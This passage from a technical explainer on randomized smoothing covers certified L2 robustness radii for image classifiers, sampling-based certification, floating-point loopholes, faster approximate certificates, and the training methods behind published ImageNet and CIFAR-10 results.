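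where M = [½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)) is a kind of average of p_A and p_B. (The appendix in which Cohen and colleagues derive this result misprints the outer exponent as 1 − α.) At p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the best α is about 1.4 and the radius is 1.91σ. As α approaches 1, the formula turns into the bound from Kullback–Leibler divergence, which certified 0.45 in the running example. Choosing α freely raises this to 0.48.

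The table gives the three radii as multiples of σ, with p_B = 1 − p_A.

| p_A | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.57 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

Li and colleagues' bound thus gave about 80% of the true radius. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the new bound is tighter but say its derivation is hard to extend to other norms because it needs noise that is the same in every direction. They add that their own method also gives an L1 guarantee from Laplace noise, which is tight for two classes. Their objection is only partly right, because although the half-space step depends on the Gaussian, the Neyman–Pearson lemma works for any two densities.

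Rényi divergence is still useful where the likelihood ratio is too complicated to work with. The Rényi divergences of independent noise sources add. Rose and Oprea value this property because they certify against attackers who can alter many training examples as well as the test image.

### Tight for all classifiers or for one

"Tight" can mean two things here, as Cohen and colleagues point out in a footnote. Theorem 2 shows that for any perturbation outside the ball, there is some classifier that it fools. Someone who deploys a smoothed network already has a fixed classifier and wants to know whether any perturbation just beyond R would fool it. Theorem 2 does not settle this, because the classifier in its proof may be very different from the deployed one.

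If the base classifier is linear with two classes, such a perturbation always exists. Let f return the sign of wᵀx + b, so that its decision boundary is flat. A Gaussian cloud centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half of its probability on that side. The majority vote therefore always agrees with f, and smoothing changes nothing. The distance from x to the boundary is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖, and the share of the cloud on the same side as x is

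p_A = Φ(|wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖)).

Substituting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives the exact distance to the boundary. An attacker can change the prediction by moving the image slightly more than R straight towards the boundary.

Even in this case, the certificate leaves out most safe perturbations. The safe region is everything on the near side of the boundary, while the certified ball touches the boundary at only one point. In the running example, an attacker who moves at 60 degrees to the shortest route needs a distance of 1.16 instead of 0.58. With 150,528 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest route, so a random direction typically either leads away from the boundary or reaches it only after a distance in the hundreds. The certificate cannot include these other safe perturbations because p_A does not depend on which way the boundary faces.

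### A robust classifier with a tiny certificate

For other classifiers, the gap between the certified radius and the true radius can be arbitrarily large. Proposition 6 of Cohen et al. gives an example with one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1. The base classifier returns −1 on the interval from −t to t and 1 elsewhere. For any small τ > 0, setting t = −Φ⁻¹(½Φ(τ)) makes the smoothed classifier return 1 at every input, although the certified radius at 0 is only τ.

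With τ = 0.1, t is about 0.61. At the input 0, the noise lands inside the interval 46% of the time and outside it 54% of the time, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 with a certified radius of Φ⁻¹(0.54), or 0.1. An interval of fixed width contains the most noise when it is centred on the noise distribution, so moving the input in either direction lowers the probability of −1. At a distance of 1, class 1 has a probability of 70%, but the best lower bound from the probabilities at 0 is 18%. That bound must also hold for a classifier whose −1 region lies entirely on one side, where a shift towards the region would raise the probability of −1.

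In the running example, suppose f returns A everywhere except in a slab about 0.006 thick that passes through the image. 1% of the noisy copies fall in the slab, so p_A = 0.99 and the certified radius is 0.58. Shifting the image can't put more than 1% of the copies in the slab, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every input. A linear classifier whose boundary is 0.58 from the image has the same p_A and certificate, but a perturbation of 0.59 can change its prediction.

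The certificate is computed from the share of the noise cloud each class occupies, so it does not depend on the location or shape of those regions. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) studied how the certificate's shortfall depends on the curvature of the decision boundary. It used noise spread uniformly over an L2 ball and a cone-shaped boundary with its tip at the input. The narrower the cone, the further the certified radius fell below the true one, and the gap widened as the dimension grew. When the cone has no width, no perturbation can change the prediction, but in high dimensions the certificate guarantees almost nothing. This extreme case is specific to noise with a hard edge, because with Gaussian noise a class predicted with probability 1 has an infinite certified radius.

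They also looked for the problem in real networks. For their uniform noise, they proved that if the certificate is exact at some input, the probability of the winning class must fall as the noise ball gets slightly larger. So wherever that probability rises, the certificate is too small. They tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained with noise balls of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, by enlarging each radius by 0.05. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which suggests that underestimates are common but not how large they are. The true share may be lower, because both probabilities are sampling estimates, and where they are almost equal, chance alone would make the estimate for the larger ball higher about half the time.

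### Attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier

Cohen and colleagues tested the gap for Gaussian noise by attacking their own ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25. For each image that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for adversarial perturbations within 1.5R and 2R. If the certificate was valid, no search within R could succeed.

The attack followed the gradient, as most attacks do. To account for the noise, at each step it averaged the gradients of the network's error over 1,000 noisy copies of the current image. It then moved the image by 0.1 in that average direction and, if the perturbation exceeded the limit, shrank it back. The 20 steps used 20,000 gradients for one image at one limit.

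Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples within 1.5R 17% of the time and within 2R 53% of the time. For about half of the images, the certificate was therefore at least half as large as the true robust radius. This gap is much smaller than Proposition 6 allows, so the worst case over all classifiers is not extremely far from this network's behavior.

Some of the other 47% of images may be robust far beyond 2R, or the attack may have been too weak. It maximised the network's average error on noisy copies, which is only a proxy for giving another class more votes than the right one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave effective attacks on smoothed classifiers outside the scope of their paper. Their success rates are therefore lower bounds on how often an adversarial perturbation exists. Part of the gap also comes from sampling. They could not compute p_A exactly, so they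 derived R from a cautious estimate, which makes R smaller than the formula would give for the true p_A.

### Probability-only certificates

All three guarantees for Gaussian noise are probability-only certificates. Such a certificate depends only on the noise distribution and the class probabilities of f under that noise at x. It can therefore cover a perturbation δ only if every base classifier with those probabilities, once smoothed, still returns A at x + δ. Theorems 1 and 2 together show that the best such certificate for Gaussian noise is the L2 ball of radius R.

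Ettedgui and colleagues formalize this definition for two classes. They compare the worst case over all classifiers that respond to the noise in the same way as f with the worst case over perturbations for f alone, which they call the perfect certificate. The perfect certificate is never the smaller of the two. In the slab example above, it would have an infinite radius.

By definition, better training can increase the certified radius only by changing the class probabilities, for example by raising p_A. Two networks with the same class probabilities at an image get the same radius there, even if one is far more robust than the other.

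It also makes limits easier to prove. To show that a probability-only certificate cannot reach some radius, one needs a single base classifier that has the right probabilities and changes its vote within that radius. This classifier does not have to resemble a neural network or be trainable. The 2020 results on L∞ concern certificates of this kind and also cover non-Gaussian noise. Ettedgui and colleagues therefore argue that the limits come from how researchers certify smoothed classifiers, not from smoothing itself.

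## Estimating the radius by sampling

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends on p_A, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network. That would require finding every region of a 150,528-dimensional space where the network returns A and adding up the Gaussian probabilities of those regions. This is easy for a linear classifier, which has only one such region, but a ReLU network divides the space into an enormous number of pieces. Numerical integration on a grid is also infeasible, since even two points along each axis would give 2^150,528 points.

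Sampling gives an estimate of p_A. The classifier labels each noisy copy of the image A with probability p_A, so the fraction of n copies labeled A estimates p_A with a standard error of √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), whatever the dimension. At p_A = 0.99 and n = 100,000, the standard error is about 0.0003. Because p_A is estimated, the certificate holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues give two algorithms: CERTIFY, which returns a class and a radius, and PREDICT, which returns only a class and needs less computation.

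### CERTIFY

CERTIFY takes the base classifier, the noise level, the image, two sample sizes and a failure rate α. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

1. Add 100 random noise vectors to the image, run f on each noisy copy, and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the guess for A.
3. Draw 100,000 fresh noise vectors and count the votes again.
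4. From the guessed class's share of the new votes, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
5. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The bound in step 4 is a Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Suppose k of the n votes went to the guessed class. The bound is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have a probability of exactly α. If the true p_A were lower than this, the probability of such a count would be less than α. Software computes the bound as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) still uses the same two-sample procedure and the same bound to certify perceptual hashes, the fingerprints that software uses to recognise altered copies of an image.

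In the running example, suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to class A. The lower bound is then 0.98899 and the radius is 0.57, about 0.009 less than if p_A were known to be exactly 0.99. With 9,900 votes out of 10,000 the radius would be 0.55, and with 990 out of 1,000 it would be 0.49. Raising the confidence by cutting α from 0.001 to 0.00001 at 100,000 samples reduces the radius by only another 0.003.

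The two samples must be separate because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a class chosen before the votes come in. A class that leads a sample has probably had some luck, so the same votes would tend to overstate its probability. Suppose an image lies almost exactly on the boundary between A and B, with each class at about 50%. Each class's bound has up to a 0.1% chance of being too high. If CERTIFY chose its class after seeing the 100,000 votes, either error could give it a faulty bound, and the failure rate could reach 0.2%. With a separate first sample, a wrong guess rarely leads to a faulty certificate, because CERTIFY abstains at least 99.9% of the time when the guessed class has a probability of 50% or less. One hundred votes are usually enough for the guess because most of f's votes tend to go to one class.

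Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class that g predicts everywhere within the returned radius R. The failure probability α, here 0.1%, comes from the random noise samples. It is not the fraction of attacks that succeed, because a correct bound covers every perturbation within R at once. Over 500 test images, the expected number of faulty certificates is at most 0.5.

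The votes also have to be independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) points out that a base classifier with memory could invalidate the estimate, for example by returning one class for its first million calls and another afterwards.

### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose f returns A on every possible input, so that the true radius is infinite. All n votes go to A. The probability of that result is pⁿ, and setting pⁿ = α gives the lower bound α^(1/n). No set of n votes can give a higher one, so CERTIFY can never return a radius above

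R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. The table lists the ceilings for other sample sizes at the same α.

| Votes, all for A | Bound on p_A | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
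| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many samples adds about half a σ to the radius. Each further tenfold increase adds less, because R grows by a smaller amount each time 1 − p_A shrinks by a factor of ten.

In 2019, CERTIFY took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours at that speed. The next table shows how many unanimous votes a larger radius needs and how long they would take for one ImageNet image on the same card.

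| Radius | Votes needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 5,100 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | 24 million | 7 hours |
| 6σ | 7 billion | 89 days |

Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, which is a little low. In practice, therefore, certifying a larger radius means raising σ, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

### PREDICT and forced abstention

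A deployed system that needs only the class can use far fewer votes. PREDICT draws n noisy copies and takes the two classes with the most votes. It then uses a two-sided test to check whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced such an uneven split between them. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. Cohen and colleagues took the test from Hung and Fithian, who had proved that it keeps its error rate even though the same votes are used to choose the two classes. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is therefore at most α.

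With 100 votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it has at least 67 votes. With 10,000 votes, 51.7% is enough. PREDICT compares only the votes for the top two classes, so unlike CERTIFY it can return a class that has no majority.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. PREDICT abstained on 12% of test images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy rose only from 65% to 68% to 69%, because g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 samples.

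Those rates are for ordinary images. An attacker can make PREDICT abstain far more often, even inside the certified radius, because the theorem guarantees only that A stays the most probable class within R, not that its lead stays large. Suppose the base classifier in the running example is the worst-case linear one. If the attacker moves the image by 0.55, class A's probability falls to 55%. The smoothed classifier still returns A, but a sample of 100 votes will rarely include the 67 for A that PREDICT requires, so PREDICT abstains about 99% of the time. With 10,000 votes, it would almost always return A at that distance. But at 0.57, A's probability is under 52%, and PREDICT abstains about a third of the time even with 10,000 votes.

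An attacker who makes the system abstain has not changed its answer, but getting no answer may be nearly as bad for the user. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which A stays ahead by a chosen margin. The Lipschitz bound on Φ⁻¹ of the score gives this radius. In the running example, within 0.37 of the image, A keeps at least 80% of the probability, and at 80% a sample of 100 votes is almost always enough to avoid abstaining. If abstention matters, 0.37 is the less misleading radius to report for a 100-vote system.

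### When rounding breaks the proof

The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but a single-precision number has only about seven significant digits. The computer therefore rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise, so some results can never occur, and which ones depends on the pixel value. As a result, the noisy image contains slightly more information about the original than the proof assumes, and a base classifier can use it.

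Voráček and Hein built a classifier whose output depends on floating-point rounding. It takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. In floating point at σ = 0.5, it returned 1 on essentially every noisy copy of 210/255 but on only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With 100,000 samples and a Clopper–Pearson bound, CERTIFY gives 210/255 a radius of 1.9, the maximum for that σ. The simpler bound in their demonstration gives 1.26. But the smoothed classifier returns the other class at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

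The trace is stronger in high dimensions. Voráček and Hein estimate that many CIFAR-10 images have a close neighbor, differing by at most 2/255 in any pixel value, for which each noisy pixel value has at most a 99% chance of being one that both images could have produced. Over 1,536 pixel values, the chance that a whole noisy image could have come from both falls to about 2 in 10 million, which leaves almost none of the overlap the certificate depends on.

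Voráček and Hein used this trick to make a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The trick can be implemented with only linear layers and ReLU units. They worry that a company that knows the test images could fake its certificates, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test.

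They fix this by making the rounding part of the base classifier. Theorem 1 holds for any f, so it holds for one that first rounds its noisy input to whole pixel levels. The rounded Gaussian has only a few thousand possible integer values, and a computer can calculate their probabilities to any precision. The program then draws these integers directly from 64-bit random numbers, without adding floating-point noise. The method assumes only a source of fair coin tosses. For 100,000 noisy ImageNet images, the chance that even one value differs from an ideal draw is below 4 in a million.

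With the same noise reused for every image, the repaired procedure took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 9.82 for the standard one. Each certificate remains valid, but the failures for different images are no longer independent. Drawing fresh noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds. On ordinary trained networks, the two procedures certified nearly the same share of images at every radius, so there is little reason to think that rounding had inflated published results. I would call the rounding problem a gap in the proof that a dishonest developer could exploit.

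It is less clear whether rounding also hurts ordinary smoothed networks. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside certified radii and reported success rates of up to 21% against smoothing on handwritten digits. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They suspect the attack counted narrow losses in a random vote as real changes of class and tried enough candidates for some to succeed by chance. Jin and colleagues propose computing the radius with intervals that track rounding error. This removed every violation they had found in linear classifiers, but it would not by itself fix the effect of rounding on the noise.

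### Better bounds and fewer samples

Work on reducing the computation needed for certification starts with using more of the information in each vote. CERTIFY sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which discards information when the dissenting votes are spread over many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the formula with both probabilities helps most at high noise levels, where f spreads its votes widely, but that the confidence intervals need care because the estimates depend on one another. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) handles this dependence by computing an exact interval for each of the m classes at a failure rate of α/m, so the chance that any interval is wrong is at most α.

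Dividing α by m reduces the radius only slightly, even with 1,000 classes. Suppose that in the running example class A has 99,000 votes, the runner-up has 100, and many other classes share the remaining 900. Even with α/m at one in a million, the two-probability formula gives a radius of about 0.65, compared with 0.57 from CERTIFY. The gain disappears when a single runner-up gets most of the votes that don't go to A, which is usually the case.

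Other methods stop sampling early. Recomputing a Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch and stopping when it looks good would break the guarantee, because each check adds another chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability 1 − α, so the program can stop at any time and keep the full guarantee for each input. Voráček introduced a version for smoothing in 2024, based on betting. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 9.8 for standard sampling, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, against 123.5, with nearly the same certified accuracy. Methods that set a sample budget for each image saved less in the same tests.

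### Replacing the samples with an approximation

Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, drops the noisy runs of the network altogether. It runs the network once on the clean image and computes how the network's internal features would respond to small changes in the input. It treats that response as linear, so Gaussian noise on the image becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores. A standard approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The method draws 100,000 lists, counts how often A has the highest probability, and uses the count to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound. The draws take little computation because they do not involve the network. Certification took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, which was 14 and 11 times faster than sampling with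 noisy runs. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, it was up to 494 times faster.

This does not preserve the guarantee of Theorem 1, although Lin and colleagues say that it preserves the formal guarantee. The theorem needs a bound on how often the real network returns A under real noise, but the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution. The paper's error analysis compares the Dirichlet distribution with the Gaussian approximation, assuming that the scores vary little, and the radius includes no allowance even for that error. The linear approximation holds for small noise, whereas at σ = 0.5 a CIFAR-10 noise vector has a length of about 28.

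The Laplace-Bridged Smoothing paper reports that, for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 certified 4.8% of images at a radius of 0.25, while its own method certified 83.4%. With 100,000 votes, ordinary sampling measures p_A too precisely to miss that many certificates, so the approximation must be assigning high probabilities to classes that the network rarely returns on noisy images.

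### Guarantees on average over inputs

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces sampling with a second network, the surrogate, which is trained on vote counts from ordinary sampling to predict the smoothed class probabilities from the clean image. Because the surrogate can overestimate p_A, Park and colleagues measure its overestimates on held-out images and choose a margin that covers most of them. At deployment, they run the surrogate once, instead of making 10,000 passes, then subtract the margin from its top probability and put the result into the usual formula. On four image collections, the share of images that RRISE classified correctly and certified at any positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share for ordinary sampling. Including the computation needed for the training data, RRISE uses less computation than ordinary sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 images,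 and less than an adaptive sampling method after about 200,000.

With CERTIFY, every image has at most a 0.1% chance of a faulty bound, whereas RRISE's failure rate is an average over images, so the bound for a particular image may be wrong every time. That average holds only if new images are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The main comparison allowed both methods a 25% failure rate, which is very lax for a safety guarantee, although Park and colleagues also tested the surrogate at rates down to 1%.

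Another gap matters more when there is an attacker. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier g is constant around the clean image, but a system running RRISE returns the surrogate's prediction, and the surrogate is an ordinary network. An attacker's perturbation may change the surrogate's prediction without changing g's, and the perturbed image is no longer exchangeable with the held-out images.

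Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also accept an average guarantee, but theirs covers perturbed inputs. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. A false approval, where the proxy approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped, can arise only from images that fail the full certificate. They choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves these failing images rarely enough.

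The inequality behind Theorem 1 also extends the bound on false approvals from clean to perturbed inputs. The proxy's decision depends on a noisy copy of the input, so its approval rate can change only slowly as the input moves. To keep false approvals below 5% under perturbations of length 0.14 at σ = 0.5, the false-approval rate on clean images must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%. Only the original image has to come from the same source as the calibration images, and the attacker can choose the perturbation.

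On ImageNet with those settings, the proxy cut the certification step from 1,950 network runs to one. Predicting the class still takes another 50 runs, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51, a speed-up of 39 times rather than the headline 1,950. The share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 56% to 49%, and at a radius of 0.5 from 48% to 28%. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image recovers the lost certificates, but it reduces the speed-up to 2.4 times, and images the proxy approves still have only the average guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method to audit large datasets or to decide which inputs to run the full certificate on, since an occasional false approval does little harm there.

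## Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Theorem 1 holds for every base classifier f, but it certifies very little unless f labels noisy copies of an image consistently. Nearly all progress since 2019 has therefore come from making f better at recognising noisy images.

### Training with noise

Networks trained only on clean photographs do poorly on the noisy ones that smoothing gives them, because the noise vectors are so long that, as Cohen and colleagues point out, natural and noisy photographs hardly overlap. In tests on CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise, Lin and colleagues report that standard smoothing certified 55.7% of images at an L1 radius of 0.5 when the network had trained on noisy images, and 10.6% when it had not. Giving the same answer for every image would score about 10%, since the ten classes are equally common.

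Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ that smoothing would use later. Otherwise they trained the network as usual, and they give a short argument for why this is a sensible thing to do. Suppose the aim is to make the sum of

log P(f(xᵢ + ε) = cᵢ)

as large as possible over the training images xᵢ with labels cᵢ. The event inside the probability either happens or doesn't, so it gives no useful gradient. The network's own confidence in the right class, s(xᵢ + ε), is a smooth stand-in for it, and the target becomes the sum of log E[s(xᵢ + ε)]. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality):

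log E[s(xᵢ + ε)] ≥ E[log s(xᵢ + ε)].

The right-hand side is the negative of the usual cross-entropy training loss, computed on noisy images. Training with noise minimises this loss, so it raises a lower bound on roughly the quantity that smoothing depends on.

The noise level used in training should match the one used for smoothing. With σ fixed at 0.5 for smoothing, Cohen and colleagues found lower certified accuracy when they trained the network at any other level, and too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much did.

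### The 2019 results

For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, as the base classifier and certified every hundredth validation image, 500 in all. For CIFAR-10, they used a 110-layer ResNet and certified the whole test set. They trained a separate network for each σ, and each certificate used 100,000 votes at a failure rate of 0.1%. The ImageNet table gives certified accuracy in per cent at each L2 radius. The column for radius 0 shows the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy.

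| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best results are therefore 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. On CIFAR-10, where the radii are smaller, the figures were:

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
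|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Certified accuracy in each row falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at the sampling ceiling of about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this ceiling but lowers accuracy at smaller radii. On ImageNet, increasing σ from 0.25 to 1.0 makes it possible to certify a radius of 3.0 but lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 points.

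More noise also lowers the share of noisy copies that class A needs for a given radius. Certifying a radius of 1.0 takes 97.7% of the copies at σ = 0.5 but only 84% at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 still has the higher certified accuracy at that radius, 37% against 33%, because its network recognises many more images. For every ImageNet radius in the table, the best σ is the smallest one that can certify that radius. On CIFAR-10 the two effects are closer to balance. The two noise levels tie at a radius of 1.0, and the larger one is ahead at 1.25, even though the smaller one can also certify that radius.

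These percentages are approximate certified accuracies, because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this, which shows with 99.9% confidence that the true value behind the 49% figure is at least 48%, so the approximation hardly matters. The choice of images matters more, because with 500 images the standard error is about 2 points, and small differences between ImageNet results mean little.

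The summary table in the paper's introduction wrongly gives σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, with an ordinary accuracy of 57%. At σ = 0.5, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 1.91. The full results in the appendix show that certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is 0% for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.0, where ordinary accuracy is 44%. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) give matching figures of 0% and 19.4% in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*.

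Lecuyer and colleagues produced the first certified ImageNet classifier, PixelDP, a year before Cohen and colleagues' work. Cohen and colleagues were the first to give a tight guarantee, which led to much higher certified accuracy. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists PixelDP's certified accuracy on ImageNet as 16% at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 33%. A loose bound lowers accuracy indirectly, because it takes more noise to certify the same radius. PixelDP's formula never certifies more than 0.57σ, so a radius of 0.5 requires a σ of nearly 0.9, while σ = 0.25 is enough with the exact formula.

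### Smoothing against convex relaxation

Other certified defences were feasible on CIFAR-10, and the convex-relaxation method of Wong and colleagues (2018) was the strongest that Cohen and colleagues tested. It replaces each ReLU unit with a looser but convex set of possible outputs, then bounds the worst score that any perturbation could produce. Cohen and colleagues used three small residual networks that Wong and colleagues had trained for L2 robustness and released. The released code only checks whether a given radius can be certified, so Cohen and colleagues used binary search to find the largest certifiable radius for each image.

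They then smoothed two networks, one with the same small architecture and a larger one that had 110 layers according to the main text but 20 according to the appendix. The small smoothed network beat the relaxation at all but the smallest radii, and the large one beat it at every radius.

The result for the small network is more informative because size can't explain it. Cohen and colleagues attribute it to the heavy regularisation that relaxation requires during training. The bound is useful only if it stays tight, and keeping it tight makes many of the network's weights exactly zero. Smoothing doesn't analyse the weights, so the network can keep its full capacity. The comparison isn't quite even, because relaxation gives a guarantee that holds with certainty from the weights alone, while smoothing needs 100,000 votes and has a small probability of failure. In the same paper, smoothing also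 beat two other methods, but its base network was larger than theirs.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Over the next few years, all the improvements to these numbers came from changing the base classifier f, with Theorem 1 and CERTIFY left as they were. Salman and colleagues began with adversarial training, the most durable of the empirical defences. Applying it to f in the standard way gave noticeably worse certificates than their own method, SmoothAdv, because it prepares f for attacks on f, whereas the smoothed classifier g has to withstand the attack. SmoothAdv instead trains f on adversarial examples of g.

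Votes have no gradient, so they attack a soft version of g. Let F(z) be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class at z. The attack looks for the nearby image x′ that maximises

−log E[F(x′ + ε)].

The attack that Cohen and colleagues had used maximised E[−log F(x′ + ε)], whereas SmoothAdv maximises −log E[F(x′ + ε)]. The order of the log and the average can change which image the attack selects. Suppose there are only two noisy copies of each candidate image. At one candidate, F is 0.9 on the first copy and 0.0001 on the second, an average of 0.45. At another, F is 0.3 on both. The older objective is 4.7 for the first candidate and 1.2 for the second, so maximising it selects the first, because F is so low on one copy. The SmoothAdv objective is 0.8 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so maximising it selects the second, where the correct class has less support on average.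 This may partly explain why the older attack found adversarial examples for only about half of the images at twice the certified radius.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors for a training image.
2. Average F over the noisy copies, take the logarithm, and move the image a short way along the gradient, keeping it within a fixed L2 distance of the original. Repeat this for several steps with the same noise vectors.
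3. Add those noise vectors to the resulting adversarial image and update the network's weights on the noisy copies.

This is only a heuristic for finding a better f. The guarantee still comes from running CERTIFY afterwards.

With the same ResNet-50, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Pretraining and extra unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.5 to 63%, but did little at large radii.

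Later training methods brought small gains. One maximised the certified radius directly, another penalised the network for inconsistent predictions across noisy copies of an input, and several replaced f with an ensemble to make the votes steadier. In Carlini and colleagues' 2022 comparison, the best specially trained ImageNet classifier reached 57% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, one point above SmoothAdv, and 23% at 3.0, about three points above it.

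### Removing the noise first

The next large gain came from separating denoising from classification. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by a group that again included Salman, puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier that has never been trained on noise. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together are a function f, and CERTIFY counts the votes of the pair. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was at first only 33% at a radius of 0.5 because the custom denoiser was not good enough.

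By 2022 much better denoisers were freely available. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise at many strengths, which is almost exactly the task a denoiser performs in smoothing. Carlini and colleagues combined a pretrained diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a pretrained classifier with 305 million parameters that scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet, without training either one further.

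The smoothed input only needed rescaling to match what a diffusion model expects, which is √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a depends on the time step and the noise has standard deviation 1. Smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying this by √a gives the expected form when σ² = (1 − a)/a, which determines a and therefore the time step. These models scale pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every distance, so the running example's σ of 0.25 becomes 0.5 and a is 0.8.

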